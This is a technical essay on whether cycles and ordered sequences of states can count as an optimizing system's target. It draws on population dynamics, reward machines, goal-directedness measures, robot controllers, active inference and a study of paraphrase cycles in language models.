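Each player may be improving at every moment while the group goes round in circles. Suppose one player chooses x to reduce a cost of xy, while the other chooses y to reduce a cost of −xy. If both follow the slope of their own cost, then

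dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x,

which are the equations of the neutral rotation that illustrated the satellite's orbit. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) makes the general point that outside a special class, the potential games, the players' joint motion does not run downhill on a single function. That leaves room for cycles and chaos. Something similar is true of the three species, each of which takes over because it does better than the species it displaces.

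Some game theorists responded by changing what counts as an outcome. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) requires that almost all starting points converge to the outcome and stay there, that every game have an outcome, and that it be efficiently computable. The first requirement is close to Flint's definition. To meet that requirement, the paper builds on a proposal by Papadimitriou and Piliouras to use Conley's chain recurrent pieces. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for at least one game, no dynamics has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent set, which is another reason not to insist on equilibria.

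Within this approach, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats cycles as a middle case between convergence to an equilibrium and chaos, in which the behaviour never stops but remains interpretable. It also reports that cycles of strategies with no arrow leading out are always stable under two standard models of learning. This precedent is useful but limited, because although specialists found it productive to call a recurrent set an outcome, an outcome need not be something that anyone is aiming at.

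### Paths separate at every saddle

A target should draw states together, but each saddle drives them apart. In the running example, if two paths pass A with slightly different populations of species 2, they separate at rate 0.2. If one has twice as much of species 2 as the other, it leaves for B about 3.5 time units earlier, and for a while the two states are on opposite sides of the state space.

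Bostock has proposed a local measure of optimization that depends on how a system responds to a small change over a short stretch of its path. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection known for its chaotic attractor, this measure often turns negative. Taken by itself, this would suggest that the system keeps switching between optimizing and doing the opposite.

But the distance between two paths is different from the distance between a path and the attractor, so paths can move apart and still all end up on the attractor. In the Lorenz system with its usual constants, neighbouring paths separate at an average rate of about 0.9, while any small volume of starting states shrinks at a rate of 13.7, to about a millionth of its size in one unit of time. The volume becomes a thin sheet that stretches as it flattens.

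The May–Leonard cycle does this in a more orderly way. While the two paths separate along the exit from A, species 3 declines on both, faster than species 2 grows. Each path therefore leaves A closer to the loop than it arrived, and the two spread out along the loop rather than away from it.

A local measure is still appropriate when the target is a particular state at a particular time, such as being at B after exactly 500 time units, because the spreading at each saddle would be evidence against such a target. When the target is a set, the test is whether the distance to the set shrinks over a full round. It does, even though the local measure may be negative for part of every visit.

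### Attractors are everywhere

The last objection is that the cycle does meet the definition, but the definition is too broad. Almost anything with friction has an attractor. If a cooling cup of tea and a team of builders are both optimizing systems, the category may not be worth studying.

Critics of Flint's essay have made two versions of this point, one of which concerns learning. They say an agent can steer many different environments toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, so agency is optimization plus learning. The May–Leonard model meets this criterion only superficially. It approaches a cycle through the same three saddles for a wide range of α and β, but it does not learn these values, and its behaviour would be the same if it could. If the values move into the range where the cycle no longer attracts, the system goes to the coexistence point instead.

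This objection is right about agents. Flint himself treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class than optimizing systems, though the critics complain that he never explains how the two differ. Showing that a set of visited states is not a target at all would also require assuming that only learners can have targets, which would mean that a growing tree has none.

The other version is that a target set is too crude, because it only divides states into those inside and those outside, whereas a utility function can rank them by degree. The difference matters for a system that cycles. Suppose state C is worth 1 and A and B are worth 0, as they might be to someone who cares only about how much data the satellite sends. A system that maximized the value of its current state would stay at C, but the cycling system leaves C every time.

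The cycle also has no settled long-run average, because without noise the share of time spent at C never converges. With additive noise that share can converge, as it does on the limit cycle. A graded measure is therefore informative for the noisy cycle and the limit cycle, but it gives no single long-run score for the exact heteroclinic cycle. Whether a state belongs to the loop is still well defined in all three cases.

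### The choice of state space

A related worry is that the verdict depends on how one describes the system. Suppose an engineer adds ten gauges to a machine and resets them all to zero at every step. If each gauge has 1,000 possible readings, the number of possible starting states grows by a factor of 10³⁰, while the target gets no larger. By the ratio of basin to target, the machine is now a far more powerful optimizer, even though it does nothing more useful.

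The worry also applies, less artificially, to the May–Leonard cycle. Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy simulated the model with logarithmic variables, in which a population of zero lies infinitely far away. The faces and the cycle are then no longer part of the state space. The path swings out further on every visit, by a factor that tends to 1.5 in the running example, and approaches no bounded set, so the same motion has an attractor only in the original variables. Mutation or additive noise removes this ambiguity by keeping the populations from falling indefinitely. The limit cycle is an attractor on both scales.

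The right scale depends on the question. To judge whether a species is effectively extinct, it makes sense to use ordinary population sizes, where a millionth and a billionth are nearly the same. Predicting how long the next visit will last requires the logarithm of population size. A claim that a system has a target should therefore state the variables and how closeness is defined, as well as the set.

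Physics also limits the choice. Daniel C, writing on LessWrong about the thermodynamics of optimization, notes that the microscopic laws are reversible, so two different states of an isolated system can never become the same state. Many states can flow into a few only in part of the system. In the running example, a small volume of states near a saddle shrinks at the rate 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which amounts to losing about 1.6 bits of information about the earlier populations per time unit. The full physical state must still contain those bits. Daniel C lists three ways an agent can account for them: release heat into the surroundings, store the information in its own memory, or use up an existing correlation with the thing it is changing.

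Flint defines an optimizing system as physically closed, but a closed system has no attractor if one tracks every particle. His definition therefore works only for a coarser description, such as population sizes or the position of a ball. This limit applies to the ball in the valley as well as to cycles, because the ball comes to rest by turning its energy into heat.

### Accepting the result

Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, accepts a broad definition of optimization. Its page *Defining optimization* notes that most attempted definitions would count any path in the basin of an attractor as optimizing, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. The group says it tends to "bite this bullet" and count attractors as optimizers, with agents as the more interesting class. It also suggests that optimization can be temporary,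 which would cover the closed population that cycles for a few rounds and then loses a species.

Counting the set of visited states as a target seems the better choice, as long as "target" isn't taken to imply much. Critics have shown that a system with an attractor can be far from an agent, but they haven't explained why an attractor on which the state keeps moving should count less than one where it comes to rest. Anyone who rejects the May–Leonard loop as a target because attractors are too common must also reject the resting point of a ball in a valley.

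Even a generous definition excludes the individual neutral loops, the ruins and Kaneko's fragile attractors, because a small push can send the path away from any of them permanently. It also rules out arbitrarily large targets. Game theorists had to do the same, because the set of all strategies meets their three requirements in every game. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* remarks that this set is not a very enlightening solution.

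## Can the order of visits be the target?

Exchanging α and β in the May–Leonard equations reverses the order of visits but hardly changes the target set. In the running example, the exchange gives α = 0.8 and β = 1.3. Near A, species 3 now grows at rate 0.2 and species 2 declines at rate 0.3, so the path goes from A to C, then to B and back to A. The three saddles do not move. The function W, which falls as the path approaches the cycle, falls at the same rate as before in any given state, because that rate depends on α and β only through their sum. *Heteroclinic Cycles of A Symmetric May-Leonard Competition Model with Seasonal Succession* (2021) gives another reversed case, α = 0.4 and β = 1.61, in which the cycle also attracts.

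The connecting orbits become mirror images of the old ones, so the two loops differ, though by less than 1 per cent here. With a limit cycle, the two loops can match exactly. Reversing the signs of the two rotation terms in the textbook equations makes paths go round the same circle in the opposite direction, while the basin and the rate of approach stay the same. A target that includes the order of visits therefore needs its own definition.

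### Three definitions

We first have to define a visit. We can draw a small region around each saddle, label it with a letter, and record that letter whenever the path enters the region, which turns the path into a list such as A, B, C, A. Symbolic dynamics, one of the branches of mathematics Altair surveys in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, treats each whole sequence as a point in a space. A target can then be a set of sequences instead of a set of states.

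**A condition on whole paths.** Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens when. Let G mean "from now on, at every visit" and X mean "at the next visit". The strict cycle is then

G(A → X B) and G(B → X C) and G(C → X A).

Only three endless sequences satisfy this condition, one for each starting state. A single push from A to C violates it, even if the system resumes the cycle immediately. No finite record could refute the weaker condition that the order holds from some visit onwards, because the order could still begin later. A more useful condition is that the order resumes within, say, two visits of any push.

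**A record of progress.** The second definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it the most reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The robot should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it has the coffee, so the reward depends on more than its location. They add a reward machine, which has a finite number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. The reward then depends only on the robot's current location and the machine's current state.

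For the cycle from A to B to C, the machine needs three states: "A due", "B due" and "C due". It advances whenever the system visits the state that is due. Location and record have nine combinations, and a system that follows the order stays in three of them:

- at A, with B due
- at B, with C due
- at C, with A due.

The ordered target is now a set again, but in a larger state space. A system that goes round backwards is in this set on only half of its visits. The machine still completes one round for every two that the system completes, so a designer who rewards each round of the machine would give this system half as much reward as one that goes forwards. The designer could penalize visits that are out of order, or add a rejecting state, which the definition in *RM-VLM* (2026) allows. But if reaching the rejecting state ended the task, a single push could end it.

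Reward machines can describe tasks that never end, but they can't count without limit. For example, no reward machine can require the system to visit B exactly as many times as it has just visited A, whatever that number is.

The third definition uses a table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of each next state from each current one. In a strict cycle, every row contains a single 1. For a noisy network with several exits, the target can be a table with other values, and the system has that target if the observed frequencies return to those values after a push.

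Such a table is complete only if the next state depends on the current state alone. Ashwin and Postlethwaite treat it as a good model when the influence of earlier visits vanishes as the noise weakens, but *Noisy heteroclinic networks* shows that this influence can persist in the limit of weak noise. If it does, the table needs a row for each recent history instead of one for each state.

### What reward can express

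Ordinary reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. If the reward depends only on which state the system enters, it can't single out even the strict cycle. Suppose the system can move from any of the three states to either of the others. Let v(X) be the reward for entering X plus the discounted value of the best continuation from there. For the cycle to be the only optimal behavior, moving to B from A must be worth more than moving to C, so v(B) > v(C). Likewise, v(C) > v(A) at B, and v(A) > v(B) at C. These can't all be true, because no function can decrease all the way round a cycle.

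Rewarding the transition itself avoids the contradiction. The reward can be +1 for going from A to B, B to C or C to A, and −1 for any other move. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses the same construction to show that any fixed rule for choosing actions based on the current state is optimal for some reward.

The limits that Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) therefore concern something else. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that assign an action to each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths that a system might follow. For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

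In the three-state cycle, one version of this task is to go round in either direction but never turn back. The system can move either way from each state, so there are eight policies, of which two are acceptable. If both are optimal, then both moves must be optimal at every state. Every mixture of the two policies is then optimal as well, including one that goes back and forth between A and B and never reaches C. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that picks from a fixed list of good actions in each state.

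These failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all their settings, some of these sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more. They also found an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

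A Markov reward can express the task of never turning back if the state includes a record of the direction. A transition table is harder to express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. The same is true of a table with entries such as 0.7 and 0.1. These results concern what reward can express, and they don't show that an order can't be a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out to specify the conditions under which goals reduce to reward, instead of accepting or rejecting the idea that they always do.

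### Measuring order in bits per switch

Suppose a system has five states and always moves to a different one. If the four possible next states are equally likely, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one comes next, so each switch carries 2 bits of information. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(10) ≈ 1.36 bits.

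The dynamics therefore fix about 0.64 bits. A strict cycle fixes all 2. In general, for n states,

bits fixed = log₂(n − 1) − Σ_i w_i Σ_j p_ij log₂(1/p_ij),

where p_ij is the probability of going from i to j and w_i is the share of visits, not of time, that go to state i. The share of visits converges even for the May–Leonard cycle without noise, whose shares of time never do.

| System | Bits if unconstrained | Bits left open | Bits fixed |
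|---|---|---|---|
| Five states, strict cycle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Five states, probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Five states, all next states equally likely | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Satellite that sends or compresses its data with equal probability | 1.58 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| A–B–C–B repeated, judged by the current state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A–B–C–B repeated, judged by the last two states | 1 | 0 | 1 |

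The last two rows describe the same sequence. From B, the system goes to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C, so a table based only on the current state misses half of the order. The measure also doesn't show which order the system follows, because the next state is fully determined in both a cycle and its reverse. Short records make the order seem stronger than it is. A completely random five-state system typically appears to fix about 0.1 bits after 100 switches, and about five times as much after 20.

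Kraut and Feudel, in *Multistability, noise and attractor-hopping*, used nearly the same measure. They simulated two coupled maps with five stable states and added noise that made the system jump from one state to another. When a constant that controls the nonlinearity was low, each state had only one possible successor, so the dynamics fixed all 2 bits. As they raised the constant, more transitions appeared, until every state could follow every other. Varying the noise strength over a wide range changed how long the system stayed in each state but not the transition probabilities. But in the heteroclinic network of *Stochastic facilitation in heteroclinic communication channels* (2021), where an input selects the sequence, strong enough noise made the switching virtually random.

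Chaotic itinerancy usually lies between the two extremes. Kaneko describes the connections between fragile attractors as "neither one-to-one nor random". But Mierski and Pilarczyk call the order of visits inherently unpredictable, which would put it close to zero. Both can be right, since they studied different cases. In Tsuda and Umemura's ring of five maps, the position even varies within one system, because the next curve depends on the previous one only after a short excursion. (The path there may return to the curve it has just left, so an unconstrained switch carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.)

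Jaworek and Pilarczyk also expect intermediate values for chaotic itinerancy, but on a different measure. They divide the state space into cells and calculate how unpredictable the next cell is at each time step. A system that moves regularly within each ruin and then picks the next ruin at random would have an intermediate value on their measure but no order when measured in bits per switch.

An engineer can also choose where a system falls on the scale. Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, trained a network of 1,500 artificial neurons to produce a different output pattern for each of three symbols, A, B and C. They then trained a feedback unit to select the next symbol. With one setting of this unit, the network repeated A–B–C indefinitely, and with another it switched among the symbols almost at random, although the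 equations contained no noise.

### The triviality objection

A large number of fixed bits shows that the next state is predictable, but it doesn't show that the system aims at that state. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, come closer to measuring aim. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. If a mouse can go either way and moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the goal of getting the cheese scores about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Any goal that the system's choices cannot affect scores zero.

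For the five-state example, however, we could invent the goal "move to the usual next state". This goal scores 0.64 bits per switch, the same number the dynamics fix, because we derived it from the behaviour. The triviality objection extends this to every system, since whatever path a system follows, someone can declare afterwards that it was aiming for that path. *Defining optimization* compares this to the argument that any series of choices maximizes some utility function. It doesn't treat the objection as a serious threat, but holds that a good definition should answer it.

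*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. One difficulty is telling a goal apart from a more detailed version of it. The goal of the May–Leonard path might be the order A, B, C, that order with each visit 1.5 times as long as the last, or one exact path through the state space.

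There are at least four ways to restrict what counts as an ordered target.

A strict cycle has a much shorter description than a random sequence. A random record of 1,000 switches among five states takes 2,000 bits, while a strict cycle takes about 7, enough to pick one of 24 cyclic orders and one of five starting points. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare describing a system as a device that turns inputs into outputs with describing it as an agent that optimizes something. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) shows how such a comparison can give each goal a weight of 2^(−λl), where l is the length of the goal's description and λ is a constant. An invented goal that merely lists the record then gets almost no weight.

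The description must list the visits, not the equations that produce them. A short program can generate a long chaotic record from a simple starting state, so if programs counted as descriptions, almost any simulated path would pass.

The order must have a **broad basin**, meaning that many starting states lead to it. The May–Leonard cycle meets this condition, but one recorded stretch of chaotic wandering doesn't, because a nearby starting state soon leads to a different sequence. Francis Heylighen's account of goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor relies on basins in a similar way. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of moving patterns in the artificial-life system Lenia, leaves open whether the shape of the basin alone could be a general measure of goal-directedness.

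**Resumption after a push.** The attracting cycle passes this test, but the neutral loops at α + β = 2 fail because a push can move the path to a small loop that never comes near A, B or C. Pushes also help with the problem of detail. If a push delays the May–Leonard path, it resumes the same order of visits but not the old timetable, so the timetable was not part of the target.

**Retargetability.** Exchanging α and β reverses the order of visits in the May–Leonard system and leaves the cycle just as attractive, but it changes all six interaction strengths between species by 0.5 each. If the strengths change gradually and together, α and β both equal 1.05 at the halfway point, and the cycling stops because all three single-species states are stable there. Inoue and colleagues' network is much easier to retarget. They switched it from A–B–C to A–B–C–B and to a five-step sequence by retraining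 only the feedback unit.

| Proposed target | Short description | Broad basin | Resumes after a push | Retargetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded stretch of chaotic itinerancy | No | No | No | No |
| Order A–B–C in the May–Leonard cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a species dies out | Only by changing several strengths |
| The same order when α + β = 2 | Yes | Only if visits need not come close to the saddles | Not after every push | Only by changing several strengths |
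| A planet's passage through the four quarters of its orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a moderate push | No |
| Order A–B–C in Inoue and colleagues' network | Yes | Not tested far from the usual path | Yes, after a small push | Yes, through the feedback unit |

The planet is an awkward case because it passes through the quarters of its orbit in a fixed order, and a moderate push doesn't change that. Requiring retargetability would exclude it, but would also count against the May–Leonard cycle. It is better to require that the system approach a set of states as well as follow an order. The planet fails this requirement, as does the satellite without an engine.

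An ordered target is therefore more than a label when the system approaches the states it visits and their order has a short description, holds across a broad basin and resumes after a push. Retargetability is better treated as a matter of degree, because it shows how separate the order is from the rest of the system. The objection is also much weaker if an observer names the sequence in advance. Anyone can fit a sequence to a past path, but few such sequences will correctly predict what the system does after the next push.

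### The redo-or-skip test

A push can also show whether the system keeps a record of its progress. Suppose it has gone from A to B and is due to visit C, when something pushes it back to A. If its next move depends only on where it is, it visits B again. If it keeps a record and the push leaves that record intact, it may go straight on to C.

The May–Leonard system visits B on every cycle. Near A, only species 2 can grow, so the path cannot go directly to C. To skip B, a system needs an exit from A to C and something that makes the path take it.

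Strictly speaking, every deterministic system's next move depends on its full present state, which includes any record it keeps. The test is informative only if the push changes the system's position and not its record. The network that repeats A–B–C–B illustrates the difficulty. It must have some memory of the previous symbol, but forcing it back to A would probably overwrite that memory too, and it would then repeat B. (Inoue and colleagues gave their network only a small push and did not try this.)

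Memory can also exist without a separate record, as in the eight-state network of Ashwin and Postlethwaite, where the previous round affected the next exit. In a noisy network with several exits, a single skip could also be due to chance. An experimenter would have to repeat the push many times and compare the results with what the system does after an ordinary arrival at A.

Repeating B shows that the system's position, or a record that the push has reset, determines its next move. The system may still have an ordered target. Repeating B is correct if the target is the rule "after A comes B, after B comes C", whereas skipping B is correct if the target is a checklist on which each item needs doing once per round. The test therefore helps to distinguish between these two kinds of ordered target.

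If the system skips B, something the push did not change affects its next move, but this need not involve a goal. For example, an old washing machine with a mechanical timer goes on to the spin cycle even if someone has just refilled the drum with soapy water. The experimenter can test whether the system responds to what B achieves by pushing it back to A twice, once leaving the result of B intact and once undoing it. For the satellite, whose task at B is to record data, undoing the result would mean erasing the data.

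| What determines the next move | Result of B intact | Result of B undone |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | Repeats B | Repeats B |
| A timer or a list of completed steps | Goes to C | Goes to C |
| A check on the result of B | Goes to C | Repeats B |

The last row is the best evidence of a goal, because the system repeats the step only when its result is missing. Such a system may need no internal memory, since the stored data can serve as the record. But a simple sensor and a switch could produce the same pattern. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues more generally that a system can compensate for disturbances without anticipating anything. It also distinguishes goals that a designer assigns to a machine from those that an organism generates by keeping itself alive. The redo-or-skip test can't distinguish the two, since a satellite may re-record lost data only because an engineer wired it that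 way.

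## Robots and language-model agents that act in stages

A robot that crawls through a pipe has to expand and contract its segments in turn, and each phase should last until the segment grips the wall or lets go of it. Engineers often generate such rhythms with sine waves or limit cycles. *Designing responsive pattern generators* (Horchler, Daltorio, Chiel and Quinn, 2015) uses a closed chain of saddles, surrounded by a stable heteroclinic channel. In such a controller, each saddle stands for one phase of the movement, and a sensor signal can push the state away from the saddle early. *Stable heteroclinic channels for controlling a simulated aquatic serpentine robot* (Mengers, Rouse and Daltorio, 2025) cites that work's finding that the strength and timing of the push influence how long the state stays near the saddle.

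### How a sensor changes the length of a phase

A small signal can have a large effect at a saddle because the state leaves so slowly at first. Let y be the activity of the next phase, and let a sensor add a steady signal s to its growth:

dy/dt = λy + s.

Suppose that λ = 0.2, that y starts at one millionth, and that the current phase ends when y reaches 1.

| Signal s | Length of the phase |
|---|---|
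| 0 | 69.1 |
| 0.0001 | 38.0 |
| 0.001 | 26.5 |
| 0.01 | 15.2 |

The same signals would have much less effect in a controller that moves through each phase at a constant speed. If a variable rises steadily from 0 to 1 in 69 time units, adding 0.001 to its speed shortens the phase only to about 65 units.

The effect of a brief push also depends on its timing. Raising y by 0.001 at the start of the phase cuts the phase from 69 units to about 35. The same push after 60 units, when y has already grown to 0.16, shortens it by only 0.03 units.

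A negative signal lengthens the phase. Here a signal of −0.0000002 cancels the initial growth, so the phase continues until the signal stops. A stronger negative signal would drive y below zero, and the state could then leave the saddle in the wrong direction, so the designer has to set a minimum value for y. If that minimum is one millionth, the robot will wait another 69 time units after the sensor releases it. A higher minimum, or a short positive signal on release, gives a faster response.

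### A swimming snake

According to Mengers and colleagues, researchers have used such controllers in several robots. In a simulated worm-like robot, force sensors adjusted the transitions between expansion and contraction, which improved its progress through a pipe. In a humanoid robot, the saddles represented postures such as standing or raising the hands, and forces on the gripper triggered the transitions between them.

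Mengers and colleagues simulated a swimming snake with six segments. Each joint has four adjustable weights, which roughly trace the joint's movement over one cycle. Doubling the weights should double the movement, so a designer can turn a snake-like gait into an eel-like one by giving the joints near the head smaller weights. When the robot meets an obstacle, touch sensors speed up the progression from saddle to saddle and change how far the joints bend.

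They compared this controller with a conventional one based on sine waves in open water, straight passages and 65 randomly generated uneven channels. The saddle-based controller was 28.8 per cent faster on average. But it had learned weights and could change both the frequency and the size of its movements on contact, while the conventional controller could change only their size. A sine-based controller could also be designed to change its frequency, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the saddles.

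These controllers can wait for a phase to finish, but if each saddle has only one exit, they can't return to an earlier phase. Suppose a robot grips an object, lifts it, carries it and puts it down. If the object slips during the lift, the robot should go back to gripping. That requires a second exit from "lift" to "grip", so the graph needs arrows in both directions between the two. The simpler of Ashwin and Postlethwaite's two methods for building a network from a graph doesn't allow such pairs of arrows, but the other does.

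### Switching without a fixed order

Engineers sometimes want the next movement to be hard to predict. Inoue and colleagues used chaotic itinerancy to achieve this in the network whose feedback unit could produce either a fixed or a nearly random order of symbols. To make each movement repeatable, they gave the network a symbol and recorded its activity over the next second. They then adjusted its connections until it reproduced this activity whenever the symbol appeared, even from a different starting state. An output unit converted the activity into a movement, such as drawing a closed curve. The feedback unit learned each order from 500 seconds of recorded activity.

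When the order was fixed, the network could repeat three symbols at two-second intervals. Another network, trained the same way, repeated ten symbols at half-second intervals. The largest Lyapunov exponent of the three-symbol network was −0.00019, close to the zero expected for a limit cycle.

With a random order, the exponent was about 0.002, which indicates weak chaos. Ten runs that started almost identically produced the same symbols for about ten seconds, or roughly three switches, and then followed different sequences. Each run still drew the correct curve for each symbol. The network also approximated a second set of transition probabilities that ruled out some switches.

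The method works only within a range of switching intervals. If the interval is too short, the small differences between runs have no time to grow, and the switching becomes periodic. If it is too long, the activity no longer follows a repeatable course up to the switch, so the feedback unit cannot learn when to act.

Inoue and colleagues tested their design in simulations. They say that Namikawa and Tani had previously made a humanoid robot switch irregularly among trained movements, but with a separate part of the network for each movement. The newer design doesn't need separate parts, which should make it easier to add movements.

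### Active inference: acting out an expected sequence

In these machines, the order comes from the equations or training an engineer chose. Active inference gives a more explicit reason to call an order a goal. In this theory, an agent uses a model to predict what it will sense, and acts to make those predictions come true. Friston and Parr (2026) explain in *The phantastic organ* that an agent can remove a mismatch between prediction and sensation by revising the prediction or by acting to change the sensation. To move an arm, the brain predicts the signals the muscles would send if the arm were moving, and reflexes then move the arm until the signals match.

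In 2011 Friston, Mattout and Kilner applied this idea to handwriting. They simulated a two-jointed arm and gave the agent a Lotka–Volterra model of the kind used for competing species and groups of neurons. The model passed six saddles in turn, each associated with a point in space, and the agent expected its fingertip to move toward the current saddle's point. *Predictions not commands* describes this as the fingertip being drawn to an "invisible moving target". Reflexes made the arm follow the target, and its movement resembled handwriting.

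The sequence existed only in the agent's model, because the mechanics of the arm favoured no particular order. A departure from the expected path therefore produced a prediction error, which the agent could reduce by moving. By contrast, the May–Leonard species return to their cycle after a push without any part of the system comparing the actual order with an expected one.

The same model could also recognize the movement when the agent only watched it. So the agent could represent the order without acting it out, which is another difference from a simple rhythm generator.

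Two such agents that expect the same sequence can respond differently to a push, depending on how much weight they give to sensory signals. Suppose someone holds the arm back at the second point. If the agent gives sensory signals little weight, its expected sequence will continue, and the arm may go straight to the fourth point when released. If the agent gives them more weight, the evidence that the arm is still at the second point can delay the sequence, and the arm will then go to the third point, so only this agent is likely to complete every step.

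### The desired behaviour as an attractor

In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2012), Friston and Ao propose a more general account, in which the desired behaviour is itself an attractor. Their example is a car that has to park on a hillside but whose engine is too weak to drive it straight up from the valley, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed.

The agent's model specifies how the car should move, using a cost c that depends on position:

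dx/dt = v, dv/dt = cv − dφ/dx,

where x is the position, v the velocity and φ the height of the landscape. Where c is positive, the agent expects the car to gain speed, and where c is negative, it expects strong friction. The real friction is the same everywhere, so the agent uses the engine and brakes to make up the difference. If c is positive everywhere except at the parking place, the car keeps moving until it gets there and then stops. The agent needs no trial runs to learn which positions are valuable, although Friston and Ao assume that it already knows the shape of the landscape.

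Friston and Ao then let the agent become satisfied, so that the parking place attracts the car less the longer it stays there. The car rolls down to the valley, rests there until the satisfaction fades, and returns to the parking place. They compare this to an animal that alternates between eating and drinking, and describe the behaviour as characteristic of winnerless competition.

The example shows that a target can include leaving a desirable state and returning to it. It can't show that order matters, because a cycle of two states is the same forwards and backwards, and it fixes zero bits per switch.

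Friston and Ao also argue that optimal control, which chooses actions to minimize total future cost, can only describe agents that eventually stop. Their claim holds for a system that only moves toward states of higher value, but not for reward in general, because an agent rewarded for each correct transition does best by repeating the cycle forever.

### The objection that a rhythm is not a purpose

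Friston and Ao write that "valuable states are just states the agent frequents". *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025) similarly characterizes an agent by the states it keeps revisiting, although it notes that comparable descriptions have not been established for some open systems. The triviality objection applies here, because a clock's hands also keep returning to the same positions.

How often an agent visits its states also leaves out the order. Friston and Ao divide any motion of this kind into a part that climbs toward more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. A simple case is

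dx/dt = −x − ωy + noise, dy/dt = ωx − y + noise.

If both variables receive independent noise of the same strength, the state spends most of its time near the origin, and its long-run distribution is the same for every ω. Changing the sign of ω reverses the average direction of rotation. If value depends only on how often the agent visits each state, the two directions are equally valuable. The order in which the agent visits states has to come from the circulating part of the motion.

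A further objection is that the designer specifies most of the behaviour in advance. *Active inference and robot control* says there is "no free lunch", since the agent's model must already contain equations with the desired attractors. Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023), in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, concede that a sequence of fixed points resembles a rhythm generator more than purposeful behaviour. To behave purposefully, they say, an agent needs a way to choose between sequences according to a goal.

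In one example, several springs attached to a particle tighten one after another and pull it from point to point. Tightening them in a different order produces a different sequence of points. The agent compares sequences by their expected free energy, which increases when the expected sensations differ from those the agent prefers, and also when sensations are hard to predict. If one point brings unpleasant sensations, for instance, the agent will favour sequences that visit it less often or not at all.

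The agent can now reject a sequence, which is a good answer to the objection that it merely follows a rhythm. But this doesn't make the order itself a goal. If the agent's preferences are about single sensations, and each sensation depends only on the current point, a cycle and its reverse score the same over a full round. The order matters only if the preferences cover transitions, or if one step makes another worthwhile. In the second case the order is a means to an end. For example, sending data achieves nothing until the satellite has recorded some.

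### A measured loop in language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model in a loop, carries out the commands in its output, and adds the results to the model's next input. Researchers have measured a cycle in a simpler system that only feeds the model's output back to it.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. The wording soon began to alternate between two similar versions. In one example, a rule "serves as a safeguard" in the odd-numbered rounds and "acts as a protection" in the even-numbered ones.

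They measured this with an edit distance d, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If M is the number of rounds and T_i is the text after round i, the score is

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(T_i, T_{i−2}),

where the sum runs from i = 3 to M. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. So does a text that never changes, but the comparisons between successive rounds rule that out, because neighbouring texts remained clearly different.

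| Model | Score on English sentences |
|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The procedure also encouraged repetition, because the researchers generated ten paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable one. Choosing one at random weakened the cycle, and choosing the least probable weakened it further but changed the meaning more.

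Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement, in which a model favours certain wordings and amplifies them each round. They add that the cycle is so robust partly because paraphrasing is reversible. If one text paraphrases another, the second also paraphrases the first. The model has to change the wording, but it assigns high probability to only a few versions, so it is likely to return to the previous one. Over successive rounds, the models assigned higher probability to their output, and a text became about as easy to predict from its successor as from its predecessor.

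Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores from 0.65 for making informal text formal to 0.87 for translation. The translation result is less surprising because translating back and forth alternates between two steps by design.

### How well the cycle resists disturbance

Wang and colleagues tried to break the cycle in several ways. Choosing one of four instructions at random in each round did not stop it, and neither did alternating among four models. A more elaborate instruction to vary the grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Making the models' choices more random increased the differences between texts, but the two-step pattern remained until the output became nonsense.

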